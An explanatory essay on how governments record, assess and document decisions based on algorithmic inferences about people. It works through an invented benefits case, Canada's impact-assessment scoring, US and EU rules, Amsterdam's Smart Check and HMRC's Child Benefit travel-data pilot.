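# Accountability records for state decisions based on model inferences

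## What an accountability record is and who uses it

Governments use computer systems to infer things about people that no official has observed, such as that a claimant has moved in with a partner or that a traveller is a security risk. Officials then act on the inference, for example by stopping a payment or adding a name to a list. An accountability record is what the office writes down and keeps so that somebody else can later understand how it got from data to action, check the steps, and get a mistake corrected. The systems range from data matching, where a program compares two lists, to statistical scores and language models. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence in their 2025 inventory and marked 445 of them as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). That count covers all uses, not only decisions about people.

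In an invented case, a woman receives a monthly child allowance that only residents may claim. On 3 March she flies abroad to look after her father, and two weeks later she returns by ferry. The border agency logs air passengers but not ferry passengers. In June the benefits office runs a program that compares the flight data with its own register. The program finds a departure and no return, and scores her case 83 out of 100 for "has left the country". Any case that scores above the office's threshold of 70 goes to a clerk as a flag, meaning a prompt to act. The clerk suspends the allowance, and in July she cannot pay her rent.

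People tend to confuse four things in a case like this. The source data showed a flight out and no flight back, and were accurate. The inference that she had moved abroad was false. The decision was the suspension, an official act that a clerk took under a rule. The consequence was the unpaid rent. Each can go wrong without the others, and each needs a different remedy. Correcting the flight data would not help her, because they contain no error. If the rule allowed a suspension only after a letter had gone unanswered, suspending payment without that step would be unlawful even if she really had emigrated. A file that reads "claimant abroad, payment suspended" omits these distinctions, so the next official to open it will take the inference for a known fact.

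A record is no less necessary when a clerk is involved in the decision. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reserves its higher standards for solely automated decisions.

### Accountability as a relationship

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. In this narrow sense, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor is the benefits office, and the forum could be a court.

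Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires at least the possibility of a sanction, or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require it, arguing that without it the actor is merely handing over information. But Bovens prefers the looser word "consequences", because ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies) often cannot punish anyone but still get people their money back.

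On this definition, publishing information is not enough for accountability. Some authorities keep public registers of the algorithms they use, but *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) argues that these registers cannot deliver meaningful accountability until it is clear who will use them, what those users need to know, and what the openness is meant to achieve. A record of a single decision likewise needs someone to use it.

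### What each forum needs

The claimant needs to know only what the office believes about her, which data that belief came from, and what would disprove it, but she needs to know it quickly. If the office writes, "You flew out on 3 March and we have no record of your return," she knows to send the ferry ticket from her return trip. She can't tell what to send if it writes only, "You no longer meet the residence condition." By Bovens's standard she is a weak forum, since she can question the office but cannot make it do anything. The appeal body can overturn the decision. It needs the same information, plus the evidence the clerk had, the rule the clerk applied, and the score with the factors that drove it.

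In English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues explain it, judges generally review how an official made a decision, not whether the outcome was right. They ask whether the official considered all the relevant information, left out anything irrelevant or factually wrong, and made the decision personally instead of handing it to someone else. To judge this, they need to see what information the official had and what the official did with it, but they can mostly do without an explanation of the model's inner workings.

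An auditor needs to know how many people the system flagged, how many of the flags were wrong, what the exercise cost and saved, and who approved it. One woman's file is of little use for this. A data protection authority wants to know whether the office had any right to use flight data for this purpose, and the GDPR requires organisations to keep records of how they process personal data partly so that regulators can inspect them. Parliament needs to know which official or institution was responsible for a decision, which Caputo distinguishes from being able to follow the reasons for it. A legislature that wants to press a minister depends heavily on knowing who was responsible. Journalists usually have no right to see the files, so they work from claimants' letters and published figures, and the only consequence they can impose is publicity.

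That can be enough to prompt the other forums to act, because the forum that finds a fault need not be the one that punishes it. In Britain, newspaper articles on the tax authority's use of faulty travel data to stop Child Benefit came before the official audit, as The Detail reported in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The National Audit Office published the audit as *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), and the tax authority's chief executive then wrote to a committee of Parliament about it (Marks, 2026).

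Different forums want different information and judge it by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A single large file for everyone is a poor solution. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, hides things as effectively as too little, whether the office intends this or forgot who would be reading. They say information should be accurate, relevant to the particular forum, proportionate to the forum's task, and comprehensible to it.

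Different readers can also have different access. An office may fear that claimants who know the threshold will learn to stay under it. This is a reason to leave the number out of letters to claimants, but not to withhold it from the auditor. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue for this kind of disclosure by audience in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They add that nobody should take an office's fear of such "gaming" at face value, since officials who act for the public may also have private reasons to prefer secrecy.

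### Records about the system and records from it

These accounts draw on two kinds of record. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records about a system from records that come from it. Records about the system, which together make up the system documentation, cover how people commissioned, built, tested and approved it. In the invented case, they would include the agreement to share flight data, the test results, the staff manual and the memo that set the threshold at 70. Records from the system describe how it ran. They would show which inputs it read on 9 June, that it produced an output of 83 and sent a flag, and that a clerk opened the case at 10.02 and suspended the payment at 10.03. Put in order of time, such entries form an audit trail.

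Chappidi and colleagues describe the difference as one between what should occur and what does occur, and much of the value comes from comparing the two. Suppose the manual tells clerks to look for recent wages from a local employer before they suspend anyone, and the log shows that a clerk clicked to suspend someone after one minute. The manual alone would suggest that the office is careful, but an appeal body that also has the log can ask how the clerk made the wage check in that time.

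Software can write much of the log automatically, but people have to enter their own reasons. The log also won't show who chose the figure of 70. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Many people handle a policy, and those who shaped it often leave before anyone notices that it works badly. Cobbe and colleagues divide the people involved into managers, who commission a system and define its purpose; developers, who build it; and users, who make decisions with it. Unless the documentation gives a name and date for each important choice, the record identifies only the clerk at the end of the process, who probably had the least say.

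### Thresholds and errors

The record should have a separate entry for the choice of threshold because it determines who gets hurt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the office has 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 have moved abroad, and compares three thresholds. A false positive is a resident the system flags, and a false negative is an emigrant it misses.

| Threshold | People flagged | Really abroad | False positives | False negatives | Share of flags that are wrong |
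|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 900 | 4,000 | 100 | 82% |
| 70 | 1,750 | 750 | 1,000 | 250 | 57% |
| 90 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 600 | 20% |

The woman in the example has a score of 83, so she loses her allowance at a threshold of 50 or 70 and keeps it at 90. A higher threshold wrongly cuts off fewer residents but lets more emigrants keep drawing the allowance. The choice of threshold depends on which mistake the office thinks is worse, and someone with the authority to make that judgement should decide.

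The row for 70 also shows how easily an accurate figure can mislead. The office could truthfully report that its system classifies almost 99% of claimants correctly, or that it wrongly flags only about 1% of residents, even though more than half of its flags are for people who never left. A useful record therefore keeps the raw counts, from which a reader can work out any of these percentages.

Real offices rarely have counts this accurate. Nobody appeals against a payment that continues, so the office doesn't find false negatives unless it looks for them. It finds false positives mainly when the claimant answers the letter. If she doesn't answer, perhaps because she couldn't follow the form, the payment stays stopped and the office may well record the case as a success. The record therefore needs separate entries for "confirmed abroad" and "did not reply".

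Cofone and Strandburg would also break the errors down by group, into what they call an error profile. They treat an uneven profile as a reason to demand an explanation and more disclosure, not as proof of illegal discrimination. If most of the 1,000 wrongly flagged residents lived near a ferry port, for example, that pattern would point to the gap in the travel data without anyone having to inspect the model. They also argue that an office can release such figures without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone cheat, which makes them an easy first disclosure.

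### Why the ordinary case file falls short

Benefits offices have always kept files, and the woman's would probably hold the flight match and the suspension letter. It would probably not record that a program treated "no return flight" as "has not returned", that this produced a score of 83 against a threshold of 70, or that a particular clerk turned the flag into a suspension under a particular rule. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome of a decision, and less often keep what connects them.

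Brandes's evidence on this point comes from companies. EU law requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content. In 18 of the 25 statements Brandes sampled, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. This evidence is too limited to estimate a rate for government decisions, but it suggests that this explanation can be missing even where the law requires it. The omission need not be deliberate. Cobbe and colleagues describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people who run a system do not think to record how the organisation around it works.

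The missing step matters because of what readers do with a record. Brandes lists four uses: explaining the decision, seeing the limits of what it established, deriving it again, and challenging it. These uses lead Brandes to ten questions that a record must answer. The limits are easy to overlook. For example, a suspension for suspected absence establishes very little, so a housing office that later finds it in a shared database should not read it as proof of emigration.

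A record can also have every field filled in and still be false. If a form ticks "officer reviewed the evidence" by default, the tick appears whether or not an officer looked at the evidence. Brandes calls the truth of a record its fidelity, and argues that checking the record alone cannot establish it. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping, and some described coworkers who adjusted the content or timing of records, or falsified them.

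A case file covers only one person, so it can't show how many others a faulty rule has affected. Australia changed its law in 2022 so that a human decision-maker had to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cutting off income support. The computer system went on cancelling payments automatically until July 2024, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found the cancellations unlawful. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* puts the number of people affected at 964. Each file like these looks like a routine cancellation when read alone, and a successful appeal corrects only one case. A program repeats its error in every matching case until somebody changes it, whereas an official who misreads the law affects only their own caseload. To find the other affected cases, the office needs a record of which rule, and which version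 of it, produced each decision.

### Whether algorithms are easier to audit than officials

That uniformity has an upside. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms can make unfair treatment easier to detect than it is among human decision-makers. An official who is asked why they refused someone may lie, or may answer sincerely and still be wrong, because people have limited insight into their own motives. Nobody can rerun the official's decision with one fact changed. An algorithm's builders, however, had to specify what it should predict, from which inputs and from which past cases, and an investigator can examine each choice. The investigator can also add the ferry crossing to the woman's data, run the system again and see whether the score falls below 70.

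The argument explicitly depends on the law requiring somebody to keep these materials and let outsiders examine them. If the office has overwritten the June version of the program, or never stored the inputs, nobody can rerun the decision. Sometimes the materials exist but outsiders can't get access to them. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and counted as protected intellectual property.

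The claim has two limits even when the condition holds. First, officials' decisions can be audited in bulk more readily than it might suggest. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single measure of unjustified disparities for both kinds of decision-maker, based on whether members of one group fare better than similarly qualified members of another. The algorithm's advantage seems to lie in the single case, where an investigator can change one fact and see whether the result changes. Second, a rerun covers only the scoring. Cobbe and colleagues point out that the trouble often starts outside the model, in the purpose it was used for or the assumptions around it. In the invented case, a rerun would reproduce the 83 exactly but would not explain why the clerk took one minute or why nobody had asked about ferries.

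Before the program runs, the office assesses whom the system might harm. It then documents the data and the model, and every later change to either. Once the system is live, staff record each decision, keep enough information to run the inference again, and note what the human reviewer actually did. Notice to the person and the appeal come next, and both are much harder to arrange for people on watchlists who never learn that they are listed. All of these records must stay complete and unaltered until a court needs one as evidence or an auditor needs several thousand.

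## Assessing the impact before the system is used

Before an agency uses a system on people, it can write an impact assessment, a structured review of whom the system may harm and what safeguards it needs. The result often determines how much the agency must later record and disclose. Detailed records for every spam filter would waste effort, but without them an appeal body would have little to check when a program stops someone's income.

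### Which systems need an assessment

Under data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire*, a team at a New Zealand agency first fills in a short threshold assessment. The decision maker who reviews it then tells the team whether to complete the full questionnaire.

Canada's federal government defines in advance which systems need an assessment. The rules come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how departments are run. According to its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system needs an assessment if it meets five conditions. A federal department must be using it. The department must have developed, bought or significantly changed it after 1 April 2020. It must be in operation, which includes a pilot that affects real clients. It must make or support an administrative decision, which is one that can affect someone's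 legal rights, privileges or interests. And it must replace or assist human judgement.

The last condition exempts programs that apply a plain legal test, such as a minimum age of 18. It would not exempt the hypothetical child-allowance program. The law reserves the allowance for residents, but somebody at the office used judgement to choose the rule that everyone without a return flight is an emigrant, which is not in the law. The guide also covers systems that match data for an officer, so it makes no difference whether anyone would call the program AI.

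In Canada, triage by machine-defined criteria is in scope even if officials make the final decisions. So are summaries that officers use to determine eligibility. The British Home Office had argued that its tool for streaming visa applications only sorted the work and that officials made the decisions. *When is a decision automated* recounts that the Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the challenge. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool* describes an AI system that condenses medical and service records for disability claims. The department stresses that its employees make every final decision, but an employee who reads only the summary will not see what it left out. Under the guide's test, leaving the final decision to employees would not exempt the system.

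The Canadian rules still have large gaps. They do not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit. They also exclude systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly since. National security systems are excluded too, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow the rules for them as far as they can.

### How Canada turns answers into duties

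A department completes Canada's questionnaire early in the design phase and again just before launch, to check that the answers still describe what it built. It then publishes the second version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (current page dated May 2026) lists 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77.

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. The tool reduces this score by 15% only if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) everything above that.

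The table below lists the main duties at each level, from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat amended the directive in 2025.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
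| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a published description of the system | Notice, plus a published description of the system |
| Explanation | General explanation on a website | Individual explanation with every denial | Individual explanation with every denial | Individual explanation with every denial |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
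| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, document the system's decisions, monitor the results and tell clients how to challenge a decision. A low level mainly reduces how much the claimant is told and how many people outside the project review the system before launch.

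### Scoring the child-allowance system

Suppose the benefits office in the invented case were a Canadian department. The maximums in this table come from the tool's current page, and the office's points are made up.

| Risk area | Office's points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 7 | 15 |
| Decision | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | 28 | 52 |
| Data | 28 | 55 |
| Total | 88 | 169 |

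The office has earned 52 of the 77 mitigation points, or 68%, so it gets no deduction. Its score is 88 of 169 points, or 52%, which is Level III, so a person must make each final decision and the deputy head must approve the system.

The project team now reconsiders four answers. The question list in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has four steps of severity for each. The team had called a suspension "difficult to reverse" but now calls it "likely reversible", because the office can pay arrears. It now expects effects to last months rather than years. It also lowers its ratings of the effect on economic interests and the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, both from high to moderate. If each step is worth one point, the total falls to 84, or 49.7%, and the system drops to Level II.

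With the four changes, the office may remove the clerk and suspend payments based on the score alone, and the deputy head no longer has to approve anything. None of the changes is a lie. Although arrears don't undo an eviction, they do make up for lost money.

Mitigation points can also lower the impact level, and they can do it faster. If the office with the original 88 points has 61 mitigation points, or 79%, it stays at Level III. One more mitigation point brings it to 80.5%, which reduces the raw score by 13.2 to 74.8. The result is 44%, which is Level II. Any project with a raw score from 87 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II this way.

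Many of the mitigation questions are about records, such as whether the audit trail identifies the version of the system behind each decision, whether staff log the cases in which they overrode it, and whether the trail shows who the authorised decision-maker is. These are good questions, but in the design phase they are worded in the future tense, so a team can answer "yes" about a log that nobody has built. The second assessment, before launch, should reveal any planned records that are still missing, provided somebody compares the answers with the software.

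If a team doesn't know the answer to a question, the tool also says it must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, a team that never looked into how long the harm lasts can therefore end up with fewer points than a team that found it lasts for years. A cautious rule would require the option with the highest score on risk questions.

### The American and European versions

The US government sorts systems into two groups without assigning points. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, calls a use of AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data quality and likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not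 build the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal.

An agency can more easily argue that a system falls outside the words "principal basis" than outside Canada's "assists". It could say that a clerk weighs the score of 83 alongside other facts, so the score isn't the principal basis for a suspension. The memorandum limits this argument somewhat by listing uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements, for example where they would seriously impede critical operations, and must report such waivers to OMB.

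Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. In their 2025 inventory, they classified 445 uses, about one in eight, as high-impact. That count does not show how many of these uses had a finished assessment or whether the assessments were good. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish their assessments, so an outsider has to ask an American agency for a copy, whereas Canadian assessments can be compared line by line.

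*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the EU's AI Act, divides high-risk systems into those built into regulated products, such as cars and medical devices, and stand-alone systems that mainly threaten fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. Providers of these systems must supply technical documentation and build in automatic logging, among other duties. The Act covers only AI, so it excludes programs that merely carry out rules people wrote by hand. A simple comparison of flight lists might therefore need an assessment in Canada but not under the AI Act.

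A listed system can still be exempt from the high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) sets out exemptions for narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, the detection of patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks, and advises reading all four narrowly. The Home Office's defence of its visa tool would fit the exemption for preparatory tasks rather well. But *Employment Spotlight*, by McCann FitzGerald, explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines deny these exemptions to any system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, as a score for "has left the country" does.

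Article 27 of the Act requires a public body to assess the system's impact before first using it. The body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they face, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

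None of this binds agencies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 EU law amending the Act, moved the duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. AI components of the EU's large border and police databases can have until the end of 2030. An agency that installs a benefits model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without an Article 27 assessment. However, the GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people at high risk.

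Article 27 also applies to police and migration authorities. A benefits office has to enter a summary of its assessment in a public EU database, whereas police, migration, asylum and border authorities register in a closed section and need not include the summary. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security.

### When departments grade themselves

Critics object that such assessments are paperwork that an agency fills in and scores itself. Two published Canadian forms allow a test of this objection. The same official completed both, for models that sort employment insurance claims by whether recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department can then close the claims whose benefit would not change.

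In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a one-off clearance of old claims, the official answered "yes" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. That answer added three points, and the total of 27 meant Level II, which required peer review and public notice. Another of the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed with a newer version of the tool, describes about 300,000 recalculations a year. The answer on scrutiny was "no", and the total of 30 points meant Level I, so the department needed neither peer review nor notice.

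The two totals are on different scales. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) describes how the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has repeatedly changed the criteria and the scoring. An older edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives a maximum of 126 points. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, and three more would have made it 26%, or Level II. If that maximum applied, the answer on public scrutiny alone decided whether an expert would review the system. Perhaps scrutiny of employment insurance really had faded, but neither form gives a reason for the answer.

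The written answers are more troubling than the points. In the second form, the same paragraph about reducing the backlog appears as the answer to six questions. Three of these ask why the effects on claimants will be brief, why their rights will hardly suffer, and why their equality, dignity and privacy will hardly suffer. A paragraph about officers' workload doesn't answer any of the three. Probably no one with the power to send the form back read it closely.

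The accuracy figure in the first form should also have been questioned. According to the form, the chance that a recalculation changes the benefit is around 10%, and the model identifies "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. A program that labelled every claim "no change" would also be right about 90% of the time. The department may have meant that the model performs better than that, but readers would need the raw counts to tell.

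Both forms also record serious gaps: the audit trail does not show who the authorised decision-maker is, and the system cannot produce reasons for its output. Those answers earned no mitigation points, but this did not change the impact level. A mitigation score below 80% has no effect on the level, and the second project scored far less than that, with 29 of the 46 points on the older scale.

The department's own score determines whether an outsider reviews its work, so a score that is too low can prevent the review that might correct it. Even when the score is high enough to require review, the department picks the reviewer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows academics, unions and advocacy groups, but also outside vendors and experts from other government institutions.

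Timing has also been a problem. In the first form, the official describes a model that "has been used", which suggests that the triage had already run by then, though the wording may only be loose. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. The Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) then required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review's findings before launch.

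People who ran the scheme have acknowledged its weaknesses. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Parliament that departments had looked for the standard they had to meet and that nobody had developed one, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Five years after the directive took effect, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) still listed a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a summary of compliance before launch. The tool's current page tells departments to approve their assessments. A signature at least gives a legislature someone to question, although that person works for the department that wants the system.

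The critics are largely right about the scores, but their case is weaker if they conclude that the exercise is worthless. Canada publishes the answers along with the points, which lets anyone see faults that a secret assessment would have hidden. For example, one official answered the same question in two ways, and one paragraph was used in place of six.

### What an assessment needs in order to stop a system

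No score on the Canadian form rules out a system. Even one with all 169 risk points could go ahead if the Treasury Board approved. One question on the form is what would happen without the system, and its five ready-made answers all describe a loss, such as higher costs or slower service. A team that thinks nothing would be lost has to write that under "Other". The 2024 review proposed banning some uses outright, such as judging from AI profiling alone how likely a person is to commit an offence. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) warns agencies not to treat its tool as authorising a proposed use, which leaves open who should refuse one.

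Amsterdam stopped a system called Smart Check, a model its welfare office had built to select benefit applications for closer investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, reconstructs the project. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and left out nationality, gender, age and postcode. It also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, which opposed the plan.

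Although the model did not use nationality, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others when the team tested it on past investigations. The team reweighted the training data until that gap had largely closed, and in 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city ended the project after spending about half a million euros on it.

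Smart Check would probably have passed a questionnaire. The city had good answers on consultation, explainability and bias, and the repaired model had passed its test on old data. The pilot on new applications uncovered the problem because the city measured wrong flags for each group and compared the model with what caseworkers already did. The results went to politicians who could still say no, before the office depended on the model. The city's public promise that the system would be fair probably helped. Stopping still took political will, since the city had already spent the money and the team could have asked for another round of reweighting.

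The invented benefits office could run a test like this cheaply before it suspends anyone. It first records that it will not launch the system if more than one flag in ten is wrong, and names the official who will decide. It then picks 200 flagged claimants at random, telephones them and checks where they live. At the threshold of 70, where 57% of flags are wrong, about 114 of the 200 would be living at home, and some of them would mention the ferry. Raising the threshold to 90 would still leave a fifth of the flags wrong, which is above the office's limit. The office would have to get the ferry data before launching, or use the flags only to send letters asking people where they live.

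## Documenting the data, the model and every later change

A pilot such as Amsterdam's tests one version of a system. If somebody then changes the rule, the data or the checks around them, the pilot's results no longer describe the system that goes live. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, ran a pilot in 2024 that used airline data to find Child Benefit claimants who had left the country. The results looked good, so HMRC got approval for a wider launch. In the version it launched, staff had moved a safeguard for practical reasons, and a search setting had changed without anyone at HMRC noticing. Within three months HMRC had stopped the payments of about 14,000 families who were entitled to them.

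Full documentation of the system at launch could have helped, and so could a log of every later change, giving the reason for it and its expected effect.

### What the file holds before launch

Much of the format comes from machine learning researchers. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document, like the datasheet for an electronic component, explaining why the data were collected, what is missing from them, and which uses to avoid. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short description of a trained model that states its intended use and gives its test results by group, since a good average can hide poor results for one group.

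Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write such technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the origin of the training data, the main design choices and the reasons for them, accuracy for particular groups, signed and dated test reports, and relevant changes over the system's life. Like the Act's other duties for benefits systems, this one applies from December 2027. It probably wouldn't have covered HMRC's handwritten matching rule even if Britain were still in the EU.

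An office needs the same information whether or not its software counts as AI. The file for the invented benefits office might look like this.

| Entry | What the office writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | To find people who still draw the child allowance after moving abroad, with the section of the law that allows the use of flight data |
| Data and known defects | Air passengers only. People who fly out and come home by ferry look absent. |
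| Safeguard for each defect | Clerks look for recent local wages before they suspend anyone. This does not protect people without an employer. |
| Rule or model | Version 1.0, with the full rule and the date it took effect |
| Test results by group | Counts of right and wrong flags, nationally and for port towns |
| Threshold | 70, with the results at 50 and 90 and the reason for choosing 70 |
| Approval | The official's name and post, the date, and the version approved |

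The safeguard row is easy to leave out because the staff manual already describes the wage check. But the manual presents the check as one step in a procedure, and a short-staffed manager may cut it. The manager would probably think harder before doing so if the file explained that the check exists because ferry passengers are missing from the data.

The approving official has to name the version, since approval of version 1.0 does not cover 1.1. The office also needs its own copy of the file if a contractor built the system.

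### Giving a reason for the threshold

Nobody can check a reason such as "70 gave the best balance", but the office can give a better one from the invented counts for its three thresholds. Let *a* be the harm of wrongly flagging a resident and *b* the harm of missing an emigrant. The total harm is 4,000*a* + 100*b* at a threshold of 50, 1,000*a* + 250*b* at 70, and 100*a* + 600*b* at 90. The total is lowest at 70 if *b* is between about 2.6*a* and 20*a*. By choosing 70, the office has decided that missing one emigrant is worse than wrongly flagging two residents but not as bad as wrongly flagging 20.

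Officials may not enjoy putting their justification for the threshold in writing, but doing so lets a minister or a judge challenge it. The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. A wrong flag does a resident little harm if it leads to a letter, but a great deal if it stops the rent money. The office therefore has to justify the threshold again whenever it changes what happens after a flag.

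HMRC's scheme used a threshold instead of a score. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders, flagged claimants who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. This was four weeks above the legal hook for action, since payments may stop after eight weeks abroad, according to an HMRC statement in Revenuebenefits' *hmrc child benefit checks*. HMRC then suspended payment immediately, before asking the claimant anything. The National Audit Office explains that HMRC thought the pilot had confirmed the case for immediate suspension, because a high proportion of the claimants it investigated were ineligible. That justification depended on the proportion staying high.

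### The 2024 pilot

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it relies on parents to report that they have emigrated. In 2021 it began talks with the Home Office about using travel data. The Digital Economy Act, which allowed the two departments to share data to combat fraud, required a pilot first.

HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office compared them with 12 months of airline data and returned 4,262 matches.

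The data had a well-known weakness in that they showed who planned to travel, because airlines send in passengers' details before departure. Britain collects no border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold the border control data on people entering. A family that cancels at the gate can therefore appear to have left, and a family that takes the ferry home can appear never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that the data alone could not establish anyone's residence.

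The official documents made the data sound more reliable than it was. HMRC's *Data Usage Agreement* (2024), which covered the pilot, and its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), which covered the rollout, both call it entry and exit data. Under the memorandum's accuracy clause, both departments are to take all reasonable steps to keep the data accurate and up to date, but this wording could apply to any government dataset. A datasheet would have listed specific problems with the data, including the cancelled flights and the missing ferries.

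HMRC's main protection against these defects was a check of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages. Experienced staff looked there for signs that the person still had a job in Britain. This cleared 527 people before HMRC contacted them. Other checks, such as whether a claimant had died, removed 79. HMRC suspended the claims of the remaining 3,656 people and asked them for proof of residence. It eventually found 2,245 ineligible and 1,411 eligible.

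The payroll check identified only 527 (27%) of the 1,938 people who turned out to be entitled. It could not help the self-employed or people without work.

The results were much worse in Northern Ireland, which has an open land border with Ireland. Someone who flies home to Dublin and drives to Belfast may never reappear in the data. According to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, the pilot flagged 129 families there and only 28 had left, so 78% of the flags were wrong, compared with 46% across the whole pilot. With 129 cases, chance can't explain the gap. Advice NI, which HMRC funds, said it would have warned HMRC about Northern Ireland if anyone had told it about the checks.

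HMRC judged the pilot a success. It found that 61% of the people it investigated were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. The cross-government board that oversees such data sharing recommended a wider rollout.

### What changed before the rollout

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff, but they were not available in time. The check takes some judgement, and HMRC thought it too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

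The workshop also replaced the pilot's 14-question form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) with one that had 73 questions. HMRC did not test the new form on anyone. HMRC believes that most claimants in the rollout received the new form, but could not tell the auditors how many.

The third change, which nobody decided on, was that the Home Office's search covered absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so nothing looked wrong. But the longer search was more likely to pick up a trip with no return record, and it made HMRC more likely to question parents about absences from before their child was born.

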